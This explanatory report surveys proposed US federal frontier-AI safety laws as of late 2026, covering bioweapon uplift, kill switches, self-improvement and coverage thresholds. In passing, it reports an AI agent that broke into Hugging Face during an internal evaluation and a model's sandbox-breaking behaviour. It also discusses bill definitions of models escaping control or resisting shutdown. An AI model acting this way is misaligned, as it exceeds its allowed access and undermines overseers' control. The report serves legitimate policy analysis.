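# Proposed US federal safety requirements for frontier AI: bioweapon help, human control and self-improvement

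## What Congress is being asked to require, and what the law requires now

Frontier AI safety requirements are duties that federal law would place on the handful of companies building the most capable AI models. Members of Congress, AI companies and campaign groups have proposed many versions, most of which draw on the same three demands: that models give no one meaningful help toward a biological weapon, that people be able to stop a model once it is running, and that companies not let their models build their own successors without safeguards. As of 6 December 2026, no federal statute requires any of these.

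Specialists have a term for each demand. *Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. Whether a model's help is "meaningful" depends on how much uplift it provides. A model that repeats a textbook's account of anthrax provides little, while one that can coach a novice through failed laboratory work may provide a lot. *Loss of control* means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set, in a way they cannot promptly stop. *Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, means that AI systems build their successors, which then do that work better. RSI is "full" when no human takes part. Drafters also use a broader term, *catastrophic risk*, which in most of the bills means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one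 incident. The bills usually cover biological weapons through that definition rather than a separate ban.

### Frontier models, from training to release

A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so bills usually identify frontier models by the computing power developers used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The most common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

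Developers train a model in stages. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out roughly random. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text, over and over across an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the parameters after every error. The model picks up grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of science. In later stages, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or gives it tasks, scores the results and adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well. These stages teach the model to follow instructions, carry out long jobs with software tools, and refuse some requests. Refusal training is one kind of *safeguard*, a measure to prevent misuse of a capability. Other safeguards include filters on requests and limits on who gets access. The order of the stages matters for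 the law because the model acquires dangerous knowledge before it learns to refuse requests, so for a while the company holds a model that has the dangerous capability without that safeguard.

Developers release models in two ways. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls or rents, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter requests, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot recall those copies. People who download them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests.

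Companies use new models internally before either kind of release, for testing, writing code and research on the next model. Self-improvement, if it comes, will happen during this internal use, possibly in a model the public never sees. Developers can also lose control of a model at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. The breach began in an internal evaluation of hacking ability and involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rule that applied only from release would have come too late. The proposals differ on whether to cover internal use. The kill-switch bill, which two House members introduced two days after the disclosure, covers systems offered to third parties. The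 SAFE AI Act, a draft from December, would have the government test models before a company deploys them, even internally.

### What binds developers today

According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm summary, the current Congress had passed only one AI law by August 2026, on sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn". Otherwise, general-purpose statutes and state laws apply to frontier developers.

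California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a gap that Congress had left. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document stating how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent compliance audits, starting in 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of these rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

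These are mainly disclosure laws. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous and what it does on reaching them, but the developer picks the thresholds. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its commitments or hiding an incident, but has much less power to act if the company promised too little. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer must report a critical safety incident to a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The report must also state whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The state can therefore learn something about what happens before a model is released, but only after something has gone wrong.

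Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were already giving models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, so the order made an existing practice more formal. The order also addresses a different danger than the three demands do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity, and the benchmarks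 it commissions are for hacking ability, not for biology or self-improvement.

Outsiders have had trouble judging how demanding the tests are. The administration had still not published the testing framework on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

That same month Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation, which Tam calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (*Superintelligence* usually means AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas.) The six executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump calls this voluntary approach "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing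 AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord allows for later regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

The auditing part now has a deadline. In the first week of December, the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The deadline makes it easier to check whether companies follow through, but it covers only hiring an auditor, not passing an audit, and no frontier-safety statute makes it enforceable.

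The voluntary system may be stricter in practice than on paper. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, the largest developers now treat federal review almost as a requirement for launching a model. The arrangement lasts only as long as the president and the companies both want it, and a new developer could stay out.

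### Earlier federal attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed mandatory testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the change as a pivot from governing risk to winning a race with China. In the Senate, Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced S. 5616 in December 2024. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, but it lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Their bill would assign testing to the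 Energy Department and bar developers from deploying a covered system unless they comply, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity. The text on congress.wiki would also require the department to develop options for governing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Neither chamber has passed the bill. A year after its introduction, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

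### The proposals in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. All bills that have not become law by then will lapse, including those marked "Introduced" in the table below, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

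| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Status in early December 2026 | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July text) | Reps. Obernolte (R-Calif.), Trahan (D-Mass.) and four others | 23 July 2026 | Introduced; in House committee | Risk plans, incident reports and outside audits, under one national standard |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Rep. Trahan | 19 November 2026 | Summary published; Obernolte has not joined | Adds disclosure and audits on self-improvement; lets stronger state laws stand |
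| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D-Calif.), Maloy (R-Utah), Beyer (D-Va.) | Outline 19 November, text 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D-Calif.) | 3 December 2026 | Newly introduced | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Reps. Lieu (D-Calif.), Moran (R-Texas) | 23 July 2026 | Introduced; in House Homeland Security Committee | Developers must stay able to stop their systems, and the government may order it |
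| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I-Vt.), Rep. Casar (D-Texas) | 3 September 2026 | Announced; not yet introduced in mid-September | Permanent ban on superintelligence, temporary pause on advanced development |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Rep. Whitesides (D-Calif.) and co-leads | Second half of 2026 | Announced | CAISI tracks how far AI systems do AI research |
| Senate talks | Sens. Thune (R-S.D.), Cruz (R-Texas), Klobuchar (D-Minn.) | Under way by summer 2026 | In negotiation in September | Revision of a 2023 bill; drafts reportedly make companies answerable for reducing harms |
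| Anthropic's outline | Dario Amodei | 30 November 2026 | Company proposal | Testing with power to block, and a speed limit on self-improvement |
| OpenAI's blueprint | OpenAI | June 2026 | Company proposal | Federal evaluation of frontier releases, private assessors, liability for severe harm |

Senator Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) has a framework of her own, and a Human Control Over AI Act is also among the live proposals.

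The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the House bills. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June and then split up so that each piece could go to the right committee. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the 23 July announcement, presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The bill relies on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's risk reduction is adequate. In September, Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package could reach the House floor together in December. After the election, Trahan instead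 revised the bill to make its terms stricter and give the states a larger role. As of 26 November, Broadband Breakfast had found no bill text to accompany her section-by-section summary. A week later, Hashim and colleagues treated the revision as an active bill and reported that she was still talking to Obernolte.

The other two major bills are days old. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act first published an outline and asked experts for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, which carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act the next day. Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies since September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

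Hashim and colleagues, who plainly want legislation to pass, compare the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. They judge SAFE the strongest. Under it, the government would test models itself, while the other two bills rely on IVOs. SAFE is also the first bill to let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Of the three, only SAFE currently has a Republican sponsor. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Given what models have learned to do in the past 18 months, that delay is a serious defect, most of all for the provisions on self-improvement.

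Several narrower bills each address one demand. The AI Kill Switch Act deals almost entirely with stopping a model. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, which should help the bill if he has to reintroduce it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only require monitoring. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Moran, Whitesides and Beyer, each of whom has backed a different bill in the table, co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

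Sanders and Casar do not think safeguards are enough. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a summary of their bill that defines superintelligence partly as AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Some would say companies are already close to building AI that meets this part of the definition.

WLRN also describes the Senate talks, citing Politico's unnamed sources for the drafts. Those talks mattered most while Thune was majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, but both men lose those positions in January. In July, the committee postponed a planned session on AI bills because senators could not agree on a package.

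Senator John Kennedy (R-La.) planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in mid-September, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-Wash.) would go much further than any bill in the table by requiring AI companies to obtain a public charter, as banks do. Her framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

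The companies' own proposals go further than one might expect. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei's outline includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains a model or deploys it internally, evaluators with access like an employee's, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

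OpenAI's blueprint is vaguer on important points. The Institute for Security and Technology's marked-up commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), observes that the proposed federal check on releases would be binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up with new releases. It adds that the blueprint includes liability for severe harm, which would give the other duties consequences, only as a single principle with no workable standard. In early December, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also called for standards that keep people "in control of the future".

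None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP finds no clear consensus on which core ideas would survive into a final bill. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump signed the September accord, but that month he also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

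## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Before Congress can regulate frontier developers, it has to define them in terms that a company's lawyers can check. Drafters have used three criteria: the computing power used to train a model (*compute*), the size of the company, and what the model can do. Most bills combine them. Compute usually determines which developers are covered, and company size determines how extensive their obligations are. Covered developers must then test their models' capabilities.

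### Compute, size and capability

A compute threshold is attractive because a company can estimate the total months before a large training run, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Duties can therefore begin before there is a finished model to test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model that takes more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes both the original run and later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The printed bill has "10✖26", which equals 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the exponent. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also uses 10^26, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

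The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its compute threshold in dollars rather than operations. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, so the amount of compute needed to qualify rises as prices fall. Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so that $100 million buys 10^26. If the price then halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26, and a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to develop is no longer covered. The text doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price.

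Company size is a poor guide to danger, but a size threshold is meant to spare firms costs they could not bear. Representative Scott Franklin (R-Fla.), a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill rightly concentrates on a handful of companies. Revenue mostly measures how much a company sells. Spending on AI is a better guide to danger because it at least reflects how hard a company is trying to build something powerful. Under Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, a company can meet the size test with either measure, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act requires both for its upper tiers.

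A capability test determines coverage by the harm a model could cause. Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for systems "capable of causing catastrophic harm", a category that includes autonomous agents escaping secure test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a developer that doesn't want to know can delay the test. A company about to start training also cannot tell whether it will be covered.

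The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar formally introduced in late September, uses both capability and compute tests. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the ban applies to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The temporary pause on development has to bind companies before anyone knows what a model can do, so the bill bases it on a compute threshold, set at a tenth of the usual one.

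| Proposal | Training compute | Company size | Who could move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July), any frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | No minimum | Commerce Department, upward only |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Same | Over $50 million revenue **and** at least $1 billion AI spending, over 36 months | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Same | Over $5 billion revenue **and** at least $10 billion AI spending, over 36 months | Same |
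| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million at cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the system in the previous calendar year | Homeland Security Department, yearly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause) | At least 10^25 FLOP | – | Secretary of a new AI department, yearly |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Over 10^26 FLOP | – | Congress, by joint resolution |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large models" | Over $500 million a year from AI **or** over $1 billion a year on AI research | – |

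It is harder to tell which developers and models the newest bills would cover. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in November, and the announcement refers to "frontier labs" but gives no figures. Schiff's MONITOR Act concerns "advanced" models, and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act still had no bill text in late November.

### Three invented developers

The spending test in the FRONTIER Act is recent. The June draft defined a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft exempted any developer with less than $50 million. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a revenue test would benefit a well-funded laboratory with nothing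 to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The July text partly fixes this problem.

Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Over the past 36 months, Alder had $60 million in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI development, Birch had $8 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion, and Cedar had no revenue and spent $3 billion.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder is a large developer. It must publish a frontier AI framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, register with the Commerce Department, and normally send the department a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Birch is a very large developer. It must do all of this and also retain an independent verification organization, which reports at least twice a year on whether Birch's precautions are good enough.

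Cedar has spent two and a half times as much as Alder but has far fewer duties. It stays in the bottom tier because the bill requires "both" the revenue and the spending, and Cedar has only the spending. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a report on each new model it deploys. It does not have to register, or to publish anything if it deploys no models. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend Cedar's model in an emergency, but would first have to hear about the danger, most likely from Cedar itself or from an employee using the bill's confidential reporting channel. The FRONTIER Act places no duties on cloud companies as such. California's SB 1047, which never became law, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, CSIS notes, and a cloud company might then have noticed Cedar's training run.

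Cedar would move to a higher tier once it had a product. The bill recalculates each company's tier on the first day of every month, and a company that newly qualifies as large has at least 90 days to comply. That is rather late for a company that plans to build something very powerful before it sells anything. The same problem arises between the large and very large tiers. A developer that spent $12 billion and earned $1 billion would be large but not very large, so an auditor would check whether it followed its own plan, but no licensed body would judge whether the plan was adequate.

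The bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates but, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns Cedar directly. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". This looks like a drafting mistake, since the Kill Switch Act uses the ordinary definition, which covers any form of control. It is worth fixing because developers could use it to avoid coverage.

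The other proposals classify the three companies differently. The Kill Switch Act would exclude Alder and Cedar because neither earns close to $500 million a year. It would cover Birch if a single system costly enough to qualify earned that much last year. Birch easily qualifies under Anthropic's framework. Cedar's spending averages exactly $1 billion a year, so it exceeded $1 billion in at least one year unless it spent the same amount every year. Alder would qualify only if it had spent most of its money in a single year.

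The simplest fix to the FRONTIER Act would be to drop the revenue condition from the "large" tier. The tier would then cover Cedar without burdening small firms, because a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an auditor.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The bills must also specify which dangers their duties cover. Most of the more important duties in the FRONTIER Act refer to "catastrophic risk", and each part of the definition of that term leaves something out.

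The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a model could qualify even though, as Baker Botts observes, the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far involve no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "material". If "foreseeable" meant what the developer actually foresaw, a developer could benefit from ignorance. Courts more often ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. That test is better, but it is hard to apply to a capability that no earlier model had, because there is little evidence to judge from. The risk may come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition covers a model that sits unused on a server where someone could steal it.

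The harm must also meet the usual threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in property damage. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but need not be its only or main cause. Property damage can include damage to intangible property but excludes "loss of value of equity", so a stock market crash would not count.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident", a limit that the June draft lacked, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A model that carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would take $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that the thefts were one campaign and therefore one incident, but the bill does not define "incident".

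Finally, the harm must come about in one of three ways. The model may help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It may act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. A model that helped someone build an ordinary truck bomb would probably fall outside the definition, even if the bomb killed 200 people. A model used for fraud would probably also fall outside it if a human fraudster supervised it closely throughout. The bill also excludes information already available elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material.

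The most important omission in the July text is self-improvement, which it addresses only indirectly, unlike Trahan's revision. A company could hand its entire research program over to its models without creating a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, unless doing so would foreseeably result in an escape or another listed harm on the required scale.

The exact threshold probably matters less than it seems to. It applies to what a model might do, and a model that could help someone kill 60 people with a pathogen could very likely help kill 6,000. The number matters more for cyberattacks and theft, where losses vary widely in size. A high threshold also keeps the regulator out of ordinary product safety, which is a reasonable aim for a law about a few companies.

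Some duties apply well below the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report loss of control of a model even if it harms nobody, and the same goes for unauthorized access to a model's weights. The Kill Switch Act sets its figures at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the harm must have already happened. It also has triggers that require no harm, such as a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction. Anthropic's draft bill uses the 50-person and $1 billion figures to decide when the government may block a model. Baker Botts lists only three sources of risk that would count: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

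### Thresholds that age

A compute threshold set today will cover the wrong models within a few years, and it can err in both directions. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 FLOP, and some of the models they train will be unremarkable for their time. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP this year and the compute needed halves each year, so that in two years it takes 10^26. The FRONTIER Act covers only models above that figure, so a developer could then build the capability without becoming a frontier developer.

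The July text allows only the first kind of error to be corrected. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and must consider every two years whether an increase is warranted. The same subsection directs this official to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, accounting for "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". An Under Secretary who followed this direction might well conclude that the compute threshold should be lower, but would have no power to lower it.

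If an agency can narrow the rules' coverage but not widen it, startups and their investors can be sure that it won't extend its own reach to them. That is a reasonable argument for the restriction, but it is much weaker for the compute threshold because the revenue and spending thresholds already protect startups from the heavier duties.

The Kill Switch Act gives the regulator far more freedom. The Homeland Security Department would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and annually after that, weighing the burden on small businesses against a system's capabilities and its importance for national security. The superintelligence ban also provides for annual changes. By contrast, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a joint resolution of Congress to change its definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress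 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, like a bill.

An administration hostile to the law could use the power to update the definition of covered entities to narrow it until hardly any remained. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes", which is the right goal, but which way and how far the definition can change matters as much as whether it can change. A sensible compromise for the FRONTIER Act would be to let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold based on published evidence and leave the company-size thresholds as they are.

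### Small models that learn from large ones

Even a compute threshold that is kept up to date can miss a model that got its abilities from a larger one. In *distillation*, a developer has a large model produce many answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and then trains a smaller model to imitate them. The small model can pick up much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute, because the most compute-intensive part of the learning happened when the large model was trained. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used to train and modify a model, but it does not mention the compute used to run a larger model to produce the training material.

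The bill partly addresses this problem in its rules on emergency orders. An emergency order by the Commerce Secretary against a frontier model normally also covers altered versions of it and any model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, weights or internal representations. But this extension applies only to models developed after the order, and the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unrelated company that had distilled the model a month before the order would be unaffected.

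Moving the derived-model language into the definition of a frontier model would close much of this gap. But coverage would then depend heavily on how "in substantial part" is interpreted, because a lot of the text on the internet now comes from AI models and almost every new model learns from some of it. Open-weight and foreign models make enforcement even harder, because the developer of the large model may not know who is using it to train other models.

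### Models that never leave the building

Rules that begin at release can miss the models a company keeps for itself. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so it requires public reports on new models only when they are released outside the company. A large developer's framework must still cover how it decides whether to use a model internally, and a very large developer's verification organization must include internal use in its assessment. Emergency orders can halt internal use or development at a company of any size. But a smaller developer like Cedar could use a powerful model internally for years and have no obligations to the government unless there was an incident.

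The Kill Switch Act has a larger gap, because it covers a company only if the company offers the technology to third parties and earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this would exempt even a best-selling model in its launch year, because the model had no revenue the year before. The department could avoid that result by treating a whole product line as one technology. It would have more trouble covering a model that nobody outside the company can use.

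Broadband Breakfast identifies two reasons why the Act might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The model was unreleased, while the Act requires that the technology be on offer to third parties. The breach also began in a test, and the Act counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". On the second point, the department could argue that the test ended when the agent broke into another company's computers, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent had left any environment its developer controlled. There is no comparable argument for applying the Act to an unreleased model.

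In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", as the SAFE AI Act would require. It is still hard to say when internal deployment starts. Engineers try out partly trained versions of a model throughout its development, and a version being tested may be writing code for the company within days. A statute could name a specific event, such as the first time a model works on the company's own systems or research. It could also impose the first duties at the start of training if it used a compute threshold rather than a capability test, since there would be no model to test yet.

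## Defining and measuring help toward a biological weapon

A law can deal with a model's help toward a biological weapon in four ways. It can ban the capability, so that nobody may release a model able to give such help. It can ban the output, so that a model may contain the knowledge but must never provide it to users. It can require developers to take reasonable care. Or it can require them to assess the danger and publish the result, but let them decide what to do about it.

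Suppose a model is very good at working out why a virus culture has failed. A vaccine researcher would pay for that skill, and so might someone trying to grow a pathogen for a weapon. A capability ban would keep the model from both. An output ban would let the developer sell it, but a single harmful answer among billions would break the law, and the developer often can't tell which customer is asking. A duty of care would require adequate precautions, so a harmful answer wouldn't be a violation in itself. A duty to disclose would let the developer sell the model to anyone, as long as it had described the risk honestly.

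The FRONTIER Act combines the last two. Under the July U.S. House text, large developers set the danger thresholds in their own published frameworks and test their models against them. Verification organizations judge whether very large developers have reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each.

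The bill compares a model's whole benefit with its whole risk, so a model with large benefits can pass even if its developer leaves out a cheap precaution. Suppose a model is expected to save 100,000 lives through faster drug discovery but has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected deaths are 10,000, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer didn't install a cheap filter that could halve the risk. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the precaution the defendant left out was worth its cost. That test works better for a product whose benefits may be enormous.

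Senate negotiators were considering a standard closer to negligence in September. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Courts often look at what similar companies do, but that offers little guidance when there are only a few such companies and all are new to the problem.

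Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to proposing a capability ban in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes mandatory third-party testing for four dangers, including biological weapons, and a government power to block models that present "unacceptable risks". That power would depend on risk rather than capability alone, so a developer could presumably still release a very capable model if its safeguards were good.

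### The cost of a flat ban

Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, as MCNAIR notes in a review of the company's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1. A literal ban on the capability would therefore take existing products off the market, and any medical benefits they provide would be lost.

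The skills needed to make a biological weapon are hard to separate from those used in legitimate research. Growing a virus, altering it and finding out why an experiment failed are routine work in vaccine research. To withhold dangerous help, Anthropic had its Fable 5 model pass requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The November version, Fable 5.2, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version but still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic can make exceptions for laboratories it has vetted, whereas a flat statutory ban would have no exceptions.

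Governments also want AI to advance medical research. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money, is meant to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A US law that made such medical work impossible in order to prevent weapons development would be a mistake, particularly since vaccines are part of the defense against an attack.

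### What "publicly available" leaves out

The FRONTIER Act limits which help counts and is meant to leave ordinary science alone. Under the bill, a model's contribution to a biological weapon can create a catastrophic risk only if it consists of "assistance that is not publicly available". A separate provision excludes any risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model.

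The exclusion has a sensible aim, since nobody should need a license to repeat what is in an encyclopedia. But it covers "information", while the other provision covers "assistance", which is broader. Information is only the content of an answer. Assistance can include choosing which of ten published methods suits a person's equipment, explaining a step left unexplained in a paper, or finding the mistake in a description of a failed experiment. A developer's lawyer would argue that the exclusion applies because every fact in the answer appears in some paper. The government's lawyer would reply that no paper explains what went wrong in this particular user's experiment, so neither the help nor its form is public.

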